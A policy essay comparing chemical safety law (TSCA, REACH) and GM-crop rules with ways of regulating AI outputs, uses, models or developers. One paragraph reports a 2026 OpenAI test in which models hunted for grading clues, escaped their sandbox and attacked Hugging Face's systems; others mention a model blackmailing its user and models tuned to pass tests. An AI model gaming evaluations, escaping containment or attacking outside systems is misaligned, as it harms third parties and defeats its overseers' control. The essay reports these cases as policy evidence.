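# Regulating AI outputs or AI models: what chemical safety law shows

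## What chemical safety laws require

AI systems can design molecules, write programs and make fake videos, and governments have to decide whether to regulate these outputs or the AI models that produce them. An output rule is a legal duty or ban that applies to the molecule, program or video itself, whatever system made it. A model rule applies a duty, such as testing before release, to the AI model.

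Chemical safety law has used output rules for about fifty years. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers most industrial chemicals. The European Union's counterpart, the regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH), has been in force since 2007. Both laws regulate substances one at a time, according to what each substance is. The same paperwork is required for a solvent whether a chemist found it by accident or an AI model proposed it, and neither law sets any requirements for the model or its developer.

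The comparison is limited because a program or video doesn't need a factory. Someone has to manufacture a molecule before it can poison anyone, so regulators can check for it at factories or customs posts.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A chemical's hazard is its capacity to do harm. Drain cleaner, for example, burns skin and would badly injure a child who drank it, and this hazard is the same wherever the bottle is kept. Exposure is how much of the chemical reaches a person, by what route and how often. A childproof cap and a high shelf keep exposure close to nil, but a child could drink a fatal amount if the liquid were stored in an old lemonade bottle under the sink. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, which depend on both hazard and exposure. A regulator can therefore lower the risk without changing the chemical, by requiring the cap or by keeping the strongest versions out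 of household shops.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs TSCA, identifies the harmful effects a chemical may cause, then estimates how much exposure its uses will bring, as Yen and Bowers (2021) explain in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a guide to the statute for members of Congress. A toxicity test is therefore not enough to establish a chemical's risk, which also depends on how people use it, and that use can change after a regulator has reviewed the chemical.

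### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Before 1976, federal law mostly dealt with pollution at the end of a chemical's life, or with chemicals in particular uses such as pesticides. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) was meant to fill the gap. It directs EPA to find and regulate chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, a phrase Congress never defined. Congress amended the Act heavily in 2016, after years of complaints that EPA could neither get enough information about chemicals nor meet the threshold for regulating them.

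The TSCA Inventory lists the substances that companies make or process commercially in the United States. Soon after the Act passed, companies reported about 60,000 substances that were already in commerce. The law let these "existing" chemicals stay on the market without a safety review. EPA could choose to review one, but the law didn't require it to and gave no criteria for choosing. By July 2021, according to Yen and Bowers, the list had grown by more than 26,000 new substances. Many of the listed substances are inactive. EPA counted just over 41,000 that companies had made or processed between 2006 and 2016.

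Any substance not on the Inventory counts as new, and its maker or importer must send EPA a premanufacture notice (PMN) at least 90 days before commercial production begins. The notice creates a review gate, a point that a product must pass before it spreads and where someone can check it. However, small quantities for research need no notice, and EPA grants exemptions for certain low-volume substances and polymers. By mid-2021, the agency had received more than 40,000 notices and over 14,000 exemption applications.

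The company hands over what it already knows about the substance; the Act prescribes no standard set of tests to run beforehand. EPA's review can then end in three main ways:

- EPA finds that the substance presents an unreasonable risk, and must limit or prohibit it.
- EPA finds the information too thin to judge, and must restrict the substance by order while the company develops more.
- EPA finds that the substance is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, and publishes that finding. Production can start.

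EPA has regulated new substances mainly through orders issued because it lacked enough information about them. It issued 1,729 of these orders before June 2016, while Yen and Bowers count only three new substances that the agency had ever regulated on a finding of unreasonable risk. Each order binds only the company that filed the notice, a weakness that matters for AI too. To hold other manufacturers to the same limits, EPA has to issue a separate "significant new use rule", which requires anyone who wants to go beyond the order's terms to notify the agency first. EPA issued such rules for more than 760 of the 1,729 orders.

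Until 2016, EPA could choose which notices to examine closely, and it focused on the substances that looked most dangerous. The 2016 amendment required it to review every new chemical but kept the 90-day limit, and EPA has reported delays since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026).

EPA can require companies to test a chemical, but it must first show that the available information is insufficient and that testing is necessary. It must also show either that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk or that companies make so much of it that substantial amounts may reach people or the environment. EPA therefore needs some sign of danger before it can require tests on a chemical made in modest amounts. Since the 2016 amendment, EPA can order testing without a full rulemaking or a company's consent.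 The amendment also barred EPA from requiring a fixed minimum set of data when it ranks existing chemicals for review.

The last step is restriction. EPA can choose from seven kinds of measure, from warning labels and record-keeping to a ban on manufacture, and apply them to a whole chemical or to particular uses. In the Act's first forty years, EPA restricted existing chemicals in only a handful of cases, including chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans, hexavalent chromium in certain cooling towers and some uses of asbestos. Congress itself wrote the phase-out of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), once common in electrical equipment, into the 1976 Act. After an appeals court threw out parts of EPA's asbestos rule in 1991, the agency gave low priority to using its power over existing chemicals, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

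Since 2016 EPA has had to review existing chemicals on a schedule. It designates some as high priority and evaluates each of these without regard to cost. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule that removes that risk, and it weighs economic consequences only at that stage. An evaluation can take up to three and a half years, and the rule up to four more with extensions. Companies may then have up to five years to comply, so the whole process can take twelve and a half years.

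Methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, shows how long regulation can take. EPA had assessed some of its risks by 2014 and chose it in 2016 as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate fully. In 2019 EPA banned the solvent in paint removers for consumers but left commercial paint removal for further study. It issued the full evaluation in June 2020 and a rule to end all consumer uses in 2024. Companies challenged that rule in court, and the Fifth Circuit decided the case on 15 September 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*).

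That dispute also concerned how far a law about products should regulate them use by use. EPA can judge a chemical once, as a whole, or make a separate finding for each use. Its 2017 procedures allowed both. In 2024 it adopted the whole-chemical approach, and in 2025 it proposed returning to separate findings, with more freedom to leave some uses out of an evaluation. Industry groups told EPA that this would focus its effort where the risk is greatest. Environmental groups and 15 state attorneys general replied that it would understate people's actual exposure, since the same worker or child may encounter a chemical in several uses. Latham & Watkins expected a lawsuit if EPA went ahead.

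TSCA also excludes drugs, medical devices, food and food additives, cosmetics, pesticides, tobacco, firearms and some radioactive materials, leaving them to other laws. The exclusions mostly depend on intended use, so TSCA can cover a molecule in one use but not in another. It covers bisphenol A when a factory turns it into polycarbonate plastic or epoxy resin, but not when it serves as a material in contact with food. An AI-designed molecule would likewise fall under a different regulator depending on whether its owner wanted to sell it as a medicine, a weedkiller or a solvent.

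### REACH

The EU adopted REACH in 2006 to identify harmful chemicals better and earlier, and eventually to restrict them or phase them out, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). Article 5 of the regulation, headed "No data, no market", applies to substances that require registration. It bars a company from making such a substance in the EU or putting it on sale there until the company has registered it.

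In the first stage, registration, every company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must submit a dossier of safety data to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. Companies with the same substance file jointly and share test results. Existing substances had to be registered too, but companies got extra time. The deadline was 2010 for substances in the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous, 2013 for the next band, and 31 May 2018 for the rest, down to one tonne. REACH thereby dropped the division between existing and new chemicals on which TSCA rests.

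Companies that handle more of a substance must know more about it. The regulation's annexes set out the duties for each quantity band, and each band adds to the duties of the one below it.

| Tonnes a year, per company | What the dossier must contain, in outline |
| --- | --- |
| 1 or more | Physical and chemical properties; basic tests for skin and eye damage, allergy, mutations in bacteria, and toxicity to water fleas and algae |
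| 10 or more | A 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, toxicity to fish; a chemical safety report |
| 100 or more | A 90-day toxicity study, a study of harm to the unborn, long-term toxicity to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Fuller studies of reproduction and development, and in some cases of cancer |

Older substances in the lowest band are exempt from the toxicity tests unless something suggests they are dangerous, and companies can replace a test with other evidence if they justify it. Before running the more expensive animal studies in the two highest bands, a company submits a testing proposal to ECHA, which decides whether the study should go ahead.

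Tonnage serves here as a crude proxy for exposure. Five tonnes of a substance in a household spray may reach far more people than five thousand tonnes inside sealed reactors. But a company knows its tonnage and an inspector can check it, whereas nobody can measure exposure in advance.

Evaluation comes next. ECHA checks every dossier for completeness, but this check does not assess the quality of the contents. It examines a share of the dossiers more closely and can order a company to supply missing studies. National authorities separately evaluate substances that concern them and can seek information beyond the standard list.

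Authorisation is for the most hazardous substances. ECHA keeps a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or that persist and build up in living things. The Commission can move a substance to an authorisation list with an end date, after which nobody may use it without permission. A company that wants to keep using it must apply for its particular use and show that it controls the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

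Restriction shifts the work of making the case to the authorities. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a file to show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk. Two expert committees give opinions, one on the risk and the other on the social and economic effects, before the Commission decides with the member states. A restriction can ban a substance or limit it to certain uses or concentrations, and it can apply to quantities below one tonne.

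REACH also has gaps. It does not require registration of polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics. Medicines and food fall largely under separate laws, and the active ingredients of pesticides count as registered because regulators already review them under another law.

### Where the two laws stand

Attempts to rewrite both laws stalled in 2026. The European Commission promised in October 2020 to revise REACH, then postponed the revision several times. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which vets the quality of proposals, rejected a draft on 26 September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the Environment Commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that no proposal would come. She argued that companies needed legal certainty and that this was a bad time to reopen the law, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of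 REACH* (2026). Chemical industry associations supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it.

The Commission can still amend the technical annexes without Parliament. The annexes contain the data requirements, so the Commission could use this route to impose heavier requirements for low-tonnage substances, but not to require registration of polymers.

In the United States, the 2016 amendment let EPA charge companies fees to cover part of its costs. The fee for a new-chemical notice, for instance, rose from $16,000 in 2018 to $37,000 in 2024. The authority to charge these fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Republicans in both chambers used the renewal to propose wider changes. The House text of January 2026 would have confined evaluations of existing chemicals to hazards and exposures "more likely than not" to result in an unreasonable risk. That is a high bar for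 a safety law, because it would exclude a one-in-three chance of serious harm. The Senate text of February dealt mainly with new chemicals. Senator Kevin Cramer, who chaired a hearing on it in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2026), said it aimed to improve EPA's review of them.

Neither text had been formally introduced as a bill by late March, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). *Hearing shows partisan divide over TSCA reforms* (Borst, 2026) reported that Democrats on the House subcommittee overwhelmingly opposed the Republican draft. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers’ Latest Effort to Revise Chemical Law Lacks Consensus* (2026), there was far less consensus by June than ten years earlier. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act.

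With the midterm elections close, Congress put off the amendments. A stopgap budget law of 2 September extended the fee authority only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats then won both chambers in November. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, which bring in revenue, but would probably leave the substance of the law alone. Any wider rewrite would then fall to the Congress that takes office in January 2027, led by the Democrats, whose House subcommittee members had opposed the Republican draft.

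## What an AI rule can apply to: outputs, uses, models or developers

TSCA and REACH attach their duties to a substance. A legislature regulating AI has more options. Suppose a software company trains a large AI model, and a paint company pays for access and asks it for a new solvent. The model proposes a molecule, which the paint company then manufactures. A law could apply to the molecule, to the paint company's use of AI, to the model or to the software company.

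### Four objects of regulation

An output is a separate thing that an AI system produces and people can copy, make, sell or run. An output rule applies to such a thing even if a person made it without AI.

A use is what a person or organisation does with an AI system in a particular setting, such as sorting job applications. A use rule applies to a task because AI is doing it. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover a teacher who looks at a pupil and guesses that she is bored.

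A model is a trained system consisting of a very large set of numbers called parameters. A chatbot or other application combines one or more models with ordinary software. A model rule applies before anyone knows how people will use the model.

A developer rule applies to a company because it builds powerful AI models. The rule can cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as how the company vets its staff or protects its research secrets.

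| Object | What brings someone under the rule | Who must comply | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Making, selling or spreading a particular thing | Whoever makes, sells or spreads it | A ban on a toxic solvent |
| Use | Using AI for a listed purpose | Mainly the organisation that uses it | A ban on emotion recognition in schools |
| Model | Training or releasing a model with listed properties | The developer | Safety tests before release |
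| Developer | Spending more than a set sum on AI research | The developer | Regular reports on safety practices |

Model rules and developer rules often bind the same company, but different things trigger the duty. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A company with no such model would have had no duties under it, even if it ran its laboratories carelessly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They also describe a combined approach, in which training one very large model would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law.

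Some writers add conduct to the list. OpenAI's GPT-4o model, released in May 2024, could hold a spoken conversation and guess from a phone camera how someone felt. Dean Ball's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published the same day, pointed out that the EU's ban on emotion recognition might make the model unlawful in schools, although people read each other's faces all the time. Ball preferred conduct rules, which forbid an act such as fraud or theft whatever tool the person used. Like output rules, they apply regardless of the technology, but they cover what someone did. Fraud law covers a con artist who plays a fake voice recording to a victim, whereas an output rule could cover the recording before anyone played it.

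### Cases that are hard to sort

A molecule that an AI model designs but nobody makes is an output, because anyone with the file can copy it or send it to a manufacturer. Chemical law doesn't yet apply to it, because the duties under TSCA and REACH begin only when a company plans to make or import a substance commercially. That is early enough for a new solvent but would probably be too late for a poison that someone could make privately in small amounts. For such a poison, a government would have to restrict the design or the models that can produce it.

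If an AI system writes a thousand lines of code and a programmer changes three hundred, a rule that covers only "AI-written code" has to specify how much rewriting takes the program outside the law. An output rule avoids this problem by covering the program regardless of who wrote it. But the problem returns when a court has to decide who pays for damage, and it is worse when someone has altered a model rather than a program. In US product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier was substantially involved in building it into the finished product. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that this test fails once a company has adapted someone else's model, because nobody can separate the original part from the changes. The EU's AI Act addresses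 some of these cases by making a company that substantially modifies a system take on the legal duties of its provider.

An image may pass through several models. One generates a portrait, and another changes the face and removes the label that identified the picture as artificial. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to make such labelling possible, but *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that determined people can strip out watermarks and that some open-source models never add them. A rule about what the picture shows applies regardless of which models made or altered it. For example, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to remove a non-consensual intimate image after receiving notice of it.

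Output rules fit worst where an AI agent, a system that acts by itself, produces no file. If an agent exploits a flaw in a website and deletes some records, the website may have a log of the event, but there is nothing to copy, sell or inspect. A conduct rule can still apply if a court can find a responsible person, and California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht expects responsibility to become harder to assign as agents work for many people at once, or on instructions too vague to represent anyone in particular.

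### The case for output rules

Supporters of output rules argue that a model does no harm until someone uses what it produces, for example by manufacturing a molecule or running a program. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial stake because it invests in AI companies, makes a similar argument for punishing misuse and not regulating development. The comparison is to a hammer attack, where the law punishes the attacker and lawmakers don't write separate rules for making hammers.

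Events in the summer of 2026 weakened the comparison between AI and a hammer, which does nothing until someone picks it up. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of hacking skills in which the models looked for answers online, and for clues to the grading, instead of solving the problems. They broke out of their closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the models to the public, so an output rule that took effect at the point of sale would not have prevented the attack.

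Leicht describes a slower kind of harm, using the disputed claim that smartphones and social media worsened teenagers' mental health as an example. If they did, no single phone or app was the cause, and a regulator who examined each one before its release would have found little wrong. AI companions could have similar effects once millions of people use them.

Another argument for output rules is that outputs are easier to inspect than models. A laboratory can test a sample of solvent without knowing how it was designed. A large model is harder to understand, and tests before its release cover only the tasks the testers thought of. A commentary in Fortune (2026) raised the problem of predicting what a system would do with a tool that didn't exist when regulators certified the system.

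Inspecting one output may reveal little about the next. Every drum of a pure solvent contains the same molecule, whereas an AI system can answer the same question differently each time. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, built a system called DBOT to value companies in the manner of the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. Damodaran gives the same valuation if nothing has changed, but DBOT's valuations vary, and only about two-thirds fall within roughly 7% of the average. Such variation is a serious problem for a regulator of financial or medical advice, which a system generates afresh for each customer. It matters less for a molecule, a program or a video, which stays the same after inspection.

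Inspecting outputs also has limits when harm depends on context. The same passage could be satire on a comedy site and misinformation in a fake newspaper, so an inspector who saw only the text couldn't classify it. And an agency may receive far more outputs than its staff can examine.

Output rules treat human and machine work alike, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that AI made a dangerous program, and a company can't escape the rules by switching to another technique. The legislature also doesn't have to rewrite its definitions each time the technology changes.

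Equal treatment can still produce a bad rule if the law rests on outdated assumptions about time and expense. A law against forged recordings may work when making one takes a studio and a week, but fail when anyone can make a thousand in an afternoon. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object more generally to governing AI through laws written for other industries and purposes. They compare this to software engineers' habit of patching old code until each new feature takes more work than the last, and they want Congress to rework the rules and create a new expert agency. Their objection is strongest against existing laws, since a legislature could write a new output rule that accounts for AI's speed and low cost.

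The last argument concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't recall them, and users can retrain them on their own computers. A rule about release no longer controls those copies, but an output rule still applies to the solvent or software their owners sell.

If nobody can recall a released model, that is also a reason to have a model rule, because the period before release is the only chance to stop a dangerous one. Outputs such as videos and programs are just as hard to recall. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that courts can enforce output rules only against an identifiable defendant within their jurisdiction, and that the anonymous foreign user of a downloaded model may be beyond their reach.

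### The case for model rules

The most practical argument for regulating models is that there are few leading models and countless outputs. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies build the most advanced systems, and that each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator could know all of these companies. A security flaw in a model can also spread to every application built on it, so the developer may protect thousands of customers with one repair.

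A short list of models is only useful if a regulator can tell what belongs on it. Developers train existing models further, combine them and connect them to new tools, and it is unclear which of these changes creates a new model. Compute thresholds are precise but can miss dangerous systems. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it spent more computation on each question. Its small version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Hundreds of small models working together might also be dangerous even if none reached the threshold.

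Wang and colleagues object more fundamentally to regulating models, because one model can have many uses whose risks have almost nothing in common. The same model may write children's stories with unsuitable content, draft legal documents with invented facts and help write computer code with security holes. A rule for the model therefore tends to rely on technical features such as size, which are easy to measure but predict harm poorly. A threshold based on such features could miss a cheap misinformation bot and cover a harmless program for climate modelling.

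Supporters of model rules also argue that developers know how they trained a model and what it did in their tests, while a customer usually cannot detect a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that blackmails its own user. Giving that user the legal duty to prevent the blackmail would make little sense.

Developers know much less about what happens after the sale. A hospital knows which of its doctors rely on an AI system's advice and what happens to their patients, and the developer may know neither. Model rules can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities in their models, if finding one brings stricter duties. TSCA creates a similar incentive, because a company has to hand over only what it already knows about a new chemical. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that developers may tune their models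 to pass the required tests without making them safer.

A third argument is that some harm cannot be undone. Compensation doesn't bring back the dead, and a court can't rerun an election after a fake video has changed the result. Some attacks also happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Wang and colleagues, who generally want governments to regulate applications and consequences, accept rules based on a model's technical features when three conditions hold:

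- Rules that are neutral about technology demonstrably can't deal with the risk.
- The harm is severe and plausible, and it results from the technology itself.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh the damage it may do.

One comparison is with nuclear safety, where contamination can last so long that governments regulate the materials and plants in detail before anything goes wrong.

Preventive rules can block beneficial uses along with harmful ones, because regulators have to guess what will happen. A model's knowledge of virology could help someone build a weapon or speed up work on a vaccine, and a rule that required removing that knowledge would prevent both uses.

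Irreversible harm is also a reason to act early, but regulators can do that without regulating the model. REACH registration and TSCA notices are output rules that apply before a new chemical goes on sale. They can apply this early because an industrial chemical has to pass through a factory or a port before it reaches the public. A program posted online or a poison made at home doesn't pass through any such point. The argument from irreversible harm therefore supports model rules most strongly where an output can spread without passing a point where regulators could review it.

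### Who argues for what

Dhar and Sedoc want governments to regulate how AI is used. They think the technology itself can't provide firm guarantees, so regulators should decide how much variation is acceptable for each purpose. A financial application might have to disclose how much its answers vary, and an AI companion might have to check users' ages and detect signs of crisis. Wang and colleagues take a similar position, but want regulators to look at the whole chain of events that leads to harm. For a biological weapon, that chain includes obtaining materials and laboratory skill as well as AI advice.

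Ball's 2024 essay on conduct was partly a reply to Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that rules on use often reach further than rules on a specific technology. Ball agreed that the EU's rules reached too far, but thought conduct rules would avoid the problem. In a comment under the essay, someone, evidently Hammond, replied that this did not weaken the case for compute thresholds, which were meant to pick out a few laboratories for oversight. This objection is sound, because a law against fraud and a duty to report on large models address different problems, and a government can have both. Ball had accepted the reporting requirements for models above 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order.

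In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the most advanced AI mainly through rules on developers, with less emphasis on rules on models and uses. Their example of a bad rule on uses was HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs or services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad.

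Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because they keep running and changing their systems after release. A pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because its maker later makes a mistake, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong in how the bank runs its business. US law therefore regulates medicines product by product and many financial firms as whole companies. By the same reasoning, a molecule designed by AI is like a medicine, so chemical law is a good guide to regulating what AI models help people manufacture, and a much weaker one for services that a developer runs every day.

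Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to rules for developers that spend above a set threshold. A company might split itself up so that no part reaches the threshold, but courts have long dealt with such tricks in banking and bankruptcy. The more serious worry is that dangerous abilities could spread to developers far below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that.

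Leicht also wants to move regulation away from outputs, towards the companies, data and computing power that go into AI. Leicht mainly objects that product regulation counts harms without weighing them against benefits. The teaching skill that makes a model a good tutor could also help a criminal, and a regulator who considers only crime will restrict both uses. Leicht accepts that lighter control of outputs would mean some scams and easier crimes. These are serious harms, and Leicht's argument for accepting them is partly political. Support for AI regulation is limited, and a campaign for product rules could use it up before anyone dealt with reckless releases or with models that developers run internally.

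Others want more than one kind of rule. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) considers the risks in industries that use AI to be as important as those of the most advanced models. After the Hugging Face attack, MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee how companies conduct their experiments.

Leigh Dodds applied chemical law to AI as a thought experiment in a 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* Companies would register AI systems for well-defined purposes, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, and test them by agreed methods. Dodds suggested that AI companies could also share data and testing costs, as chemical companies do under REACH to avoid repeating animal tests. After a period, other companies might get the right to reuse a trained model, much as they can eventually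 make a medicine that someone else invented.

This scheme treats the AI system as the equivalent of a chemical, whereas an output rule would treat the system's outputs that way. REACH can therefore serve as a pattern for regulating AI systems too. Dodds saw several difficulties, including privacy, that some applications might deserve a ban instead of a registration form, and that few systems would probably need the same data. The scheme would fit a general-purpose model less well than a face-recognition system, because nobody could list all the purposes for which the general-purpose model needed testing.

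### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Plant breeders and regulators had a similar argument long before the one about AI. A product-based law regulates a finished plant based on its traits, while a process-based law regulates it based on how the breeder made it. The first is like a rule on AI outputs, and the second is closer to a rule on AI models.

Canada's rules for plant biotechnology apply to the plant rather than the technique used to produce it. In 1988, a workshop of scientists recommended that a plant's intended trait should decide whether the government assessed its safety before sale. The government adopted this approach in 1993 by amending its existing laws on seeds, food and animal feed, according to *Evolution of the Canadian regulatory system for plant biotechnology*. The reasoning was that any risk comes from the plant and from what people do with it, such as growing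 or eating it.

The EU chose to regulate the process, and its 2001 directive set separate rules for genetically modified organisms. According to *An Outlook on Global Regulatory Landscape for Genome-Edited Crops*, the reasoning behind such laws is that genes don't naturally move between species, so a technique that moves them may bring risks of its own. That was a sensible precaution while regulators had little experience of the technique.

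The European rule led seed companies to turn to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations in plants. These methods could produce the same commercially useful traits, and the directive's requirements didn't apply to them, even though the resulting crops may carry comparable or greater risks. Wang and colleagues warn that an AI law that depended on a particular training method could likewise push developers towards a different method with the same dangers.

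National systems often don't fit these labels neatly. The United States officially focuses on the risks of the product. In practice, most of the plants that the Department of Agriculture's inspection service regulated came under its rules because a particular bacterium was used to insert genes, according to *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*.

Gene editing made process rules harder to defend. Some edits are so small that they could have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding, and *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* notes that the resulting plants can be indistinguishable from conventional ones. In such cases, an inspector who has only the plant can't tell whether the rule applies. An inspector would have the same difficulty deciding whether a person or an AI model had written a program. Experience with the older technique, genetic modification, also weakened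 the case for treating it as especially dangerous. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* argues that after 25 years of commercial growing, regulators should look at what is new about a plant.

On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted new rules on gene-edited plants, which Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics. Plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once regulators have verified this. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Herbicide-tolerant plants can't qualify for the easier route, so eligibility depends on the trait as well as the size of the change. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, and they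 provide no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

The comparison between gene-edited crops and AI is weakest at the laboratory stage, because an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, before there is any product to inspect. A gene-editing tool does nothing until a breeder uses it, so the dispute over crops is about whether the technique makes the plant riskier.

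## Who must prove safety, and how much testing a regulator can review

Any safety law, whether it covers a product or the process behind it, has to decide whether a product can be sold while nobody knows if it is safe. The regulator bears the burden of proof if the product can be sold until the regulator shows that it is dangerous, and the maker bears it if the product must stay off the market until the maker shows that it is safe. The choice matters mainly because toxicity tests are slow and expensive, so for many chemicals nobody has the evidence to show either. Those chemicals stay on sale if the burden is on the regulator and off the market if it is on the maker.

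### Evidence of risk before tests for risk

Under the 1976 Act, EPA bore the burden of proof for chemicals already on the market. *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) points out that EPA had to show a possible risk to justify a test, but often needed the information from that test to show the risk. Suppose a glue additive damaged the liver after years of low exposure. Only a long animal study would reveal the damage, but EPA would have had no grounds to order the study without some sign of damage.

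EPA also had to write a regulation for each test requirement, which often took years. According to an article in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, the arrangement was a catch-22, and EPA tested a few hundred chemicals in forty years. The agency partly worked around the problem by negotiating agreements in which companies promised to supply data, and by estimating the toxicity of untested chemicals from data on similar ones.

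New chemicals did have to go through EPA review, but a company could begin production if EPA raised no objection within 90 days. *A Cautiously Pessimistic Appraisal of Trends in Toxics Regulation* (Adelman, 2010) reports that EPA had reviewed more than 45,000 new chemicals since 1979, the vast majority of them submitted with little or no health or safety data. EPA took regulatory action on only about 3,800, and manufacturers withdrew 1,700 of those.

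Delay therefore favoured the company, because a new chemical went on sale if EPA ran out of time, and an existing one stayed on sale while EPA lacked evidence.

### The asbestos ban

EPA tried to meet its burden of proof with asbestos, a mineral fibre then common in insulation, cement and brake linings. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) recounts that the agency treated asbestos as a test case because scientists had widely agreed since the 1960s that it could cause cancer. EPA began work in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 issued a rule to end almost all uses in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 with future benefits discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, which is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

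Manufacturers challenged the rule. They argued that careful controls would protect people better than a ban and that the substitutes might also be dangerous, according to an industry document in the ToxicDocs archive. A unanimous Fifth Circuit panel threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic but found EPA's evidence for a total ban inadequate. The Act at that time required the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, and EPA had compared the ban only with doing nothing. To justify a ban, it had to show that milder measures, such as warning labels, would not provide adequate protection, and to estimate how many lives each would save and at what cost. With ten products and seven kinds of measure, an agency would have to analyse seventy cases before it considered any combination.

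EPA had also declined to quantify many of the health benefits. The court accepted that unquantified benefits might decide a close case, but not that they could justify costs of any size. EPA had disclosed only after the hearings that it would fill gaps in its exposure data by analogy, so its opponents had no chance to reply.

"Substantial evidence" can be less than the weight of the evidence, if a reasonable person might accept it as adequate. But this legal standard is stricter than the test courts normally apply to regulations, and a gap at one step, such as the missing comparison with labels, could invalidate the whole rule.

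The court left in place the part of the ban that made the least difference, which covered asbestos products that manufacturers had once made but no longer did. EPA had to go back to the court to ask which parts of its rule survived (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). The agency never reissued the rule.

Many EPA staff and environmental groups concluded that no ban could pass a cost-benefit test. Rothschild disputes this using archival documents, many of which nobody outside EPA had seen. They record EPA's long quarrel with the White House budget office over whether asbestos was a job for EPA or for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. They also show that EPA refused to fully quantify the harm, although it had the information. Rothschild argues that with full figures, EPA could have shown that the benefits outweighed the costs.

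That is plausible, but EPA would still have had to analyse the milder measures, so the heavy legal burden and the agency's incomplete case probably both contributed. The effect on EPA is harder to dispute. The agency had spent ten years on the rule and compiled a 45,000-page record. After it lost, it did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same power for 25 years.

### What changed in 2016

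The 2016 amendment removed the least-burdensome requirement. Democrats in Congress accepted wider limits on the states' power to restrict chemicals in exchange for taking cost out of the decision on whether a risk is unreasonable. States had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards at the time. Rothschild thinks this was the wrong bargain, because EPA's habit of not quantifying harms would cause problems under any legal test.

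A company can no longer start producing a new chemical just because EPA has not acted, since EPA must first make a finding. The article in ACC Docket says the burden has shifted by 180 degrees. That is roughly right for new chemicals but wrong for existing ones, because EPA still has to prove that an existing chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and companies can keep selling it in the meantime.

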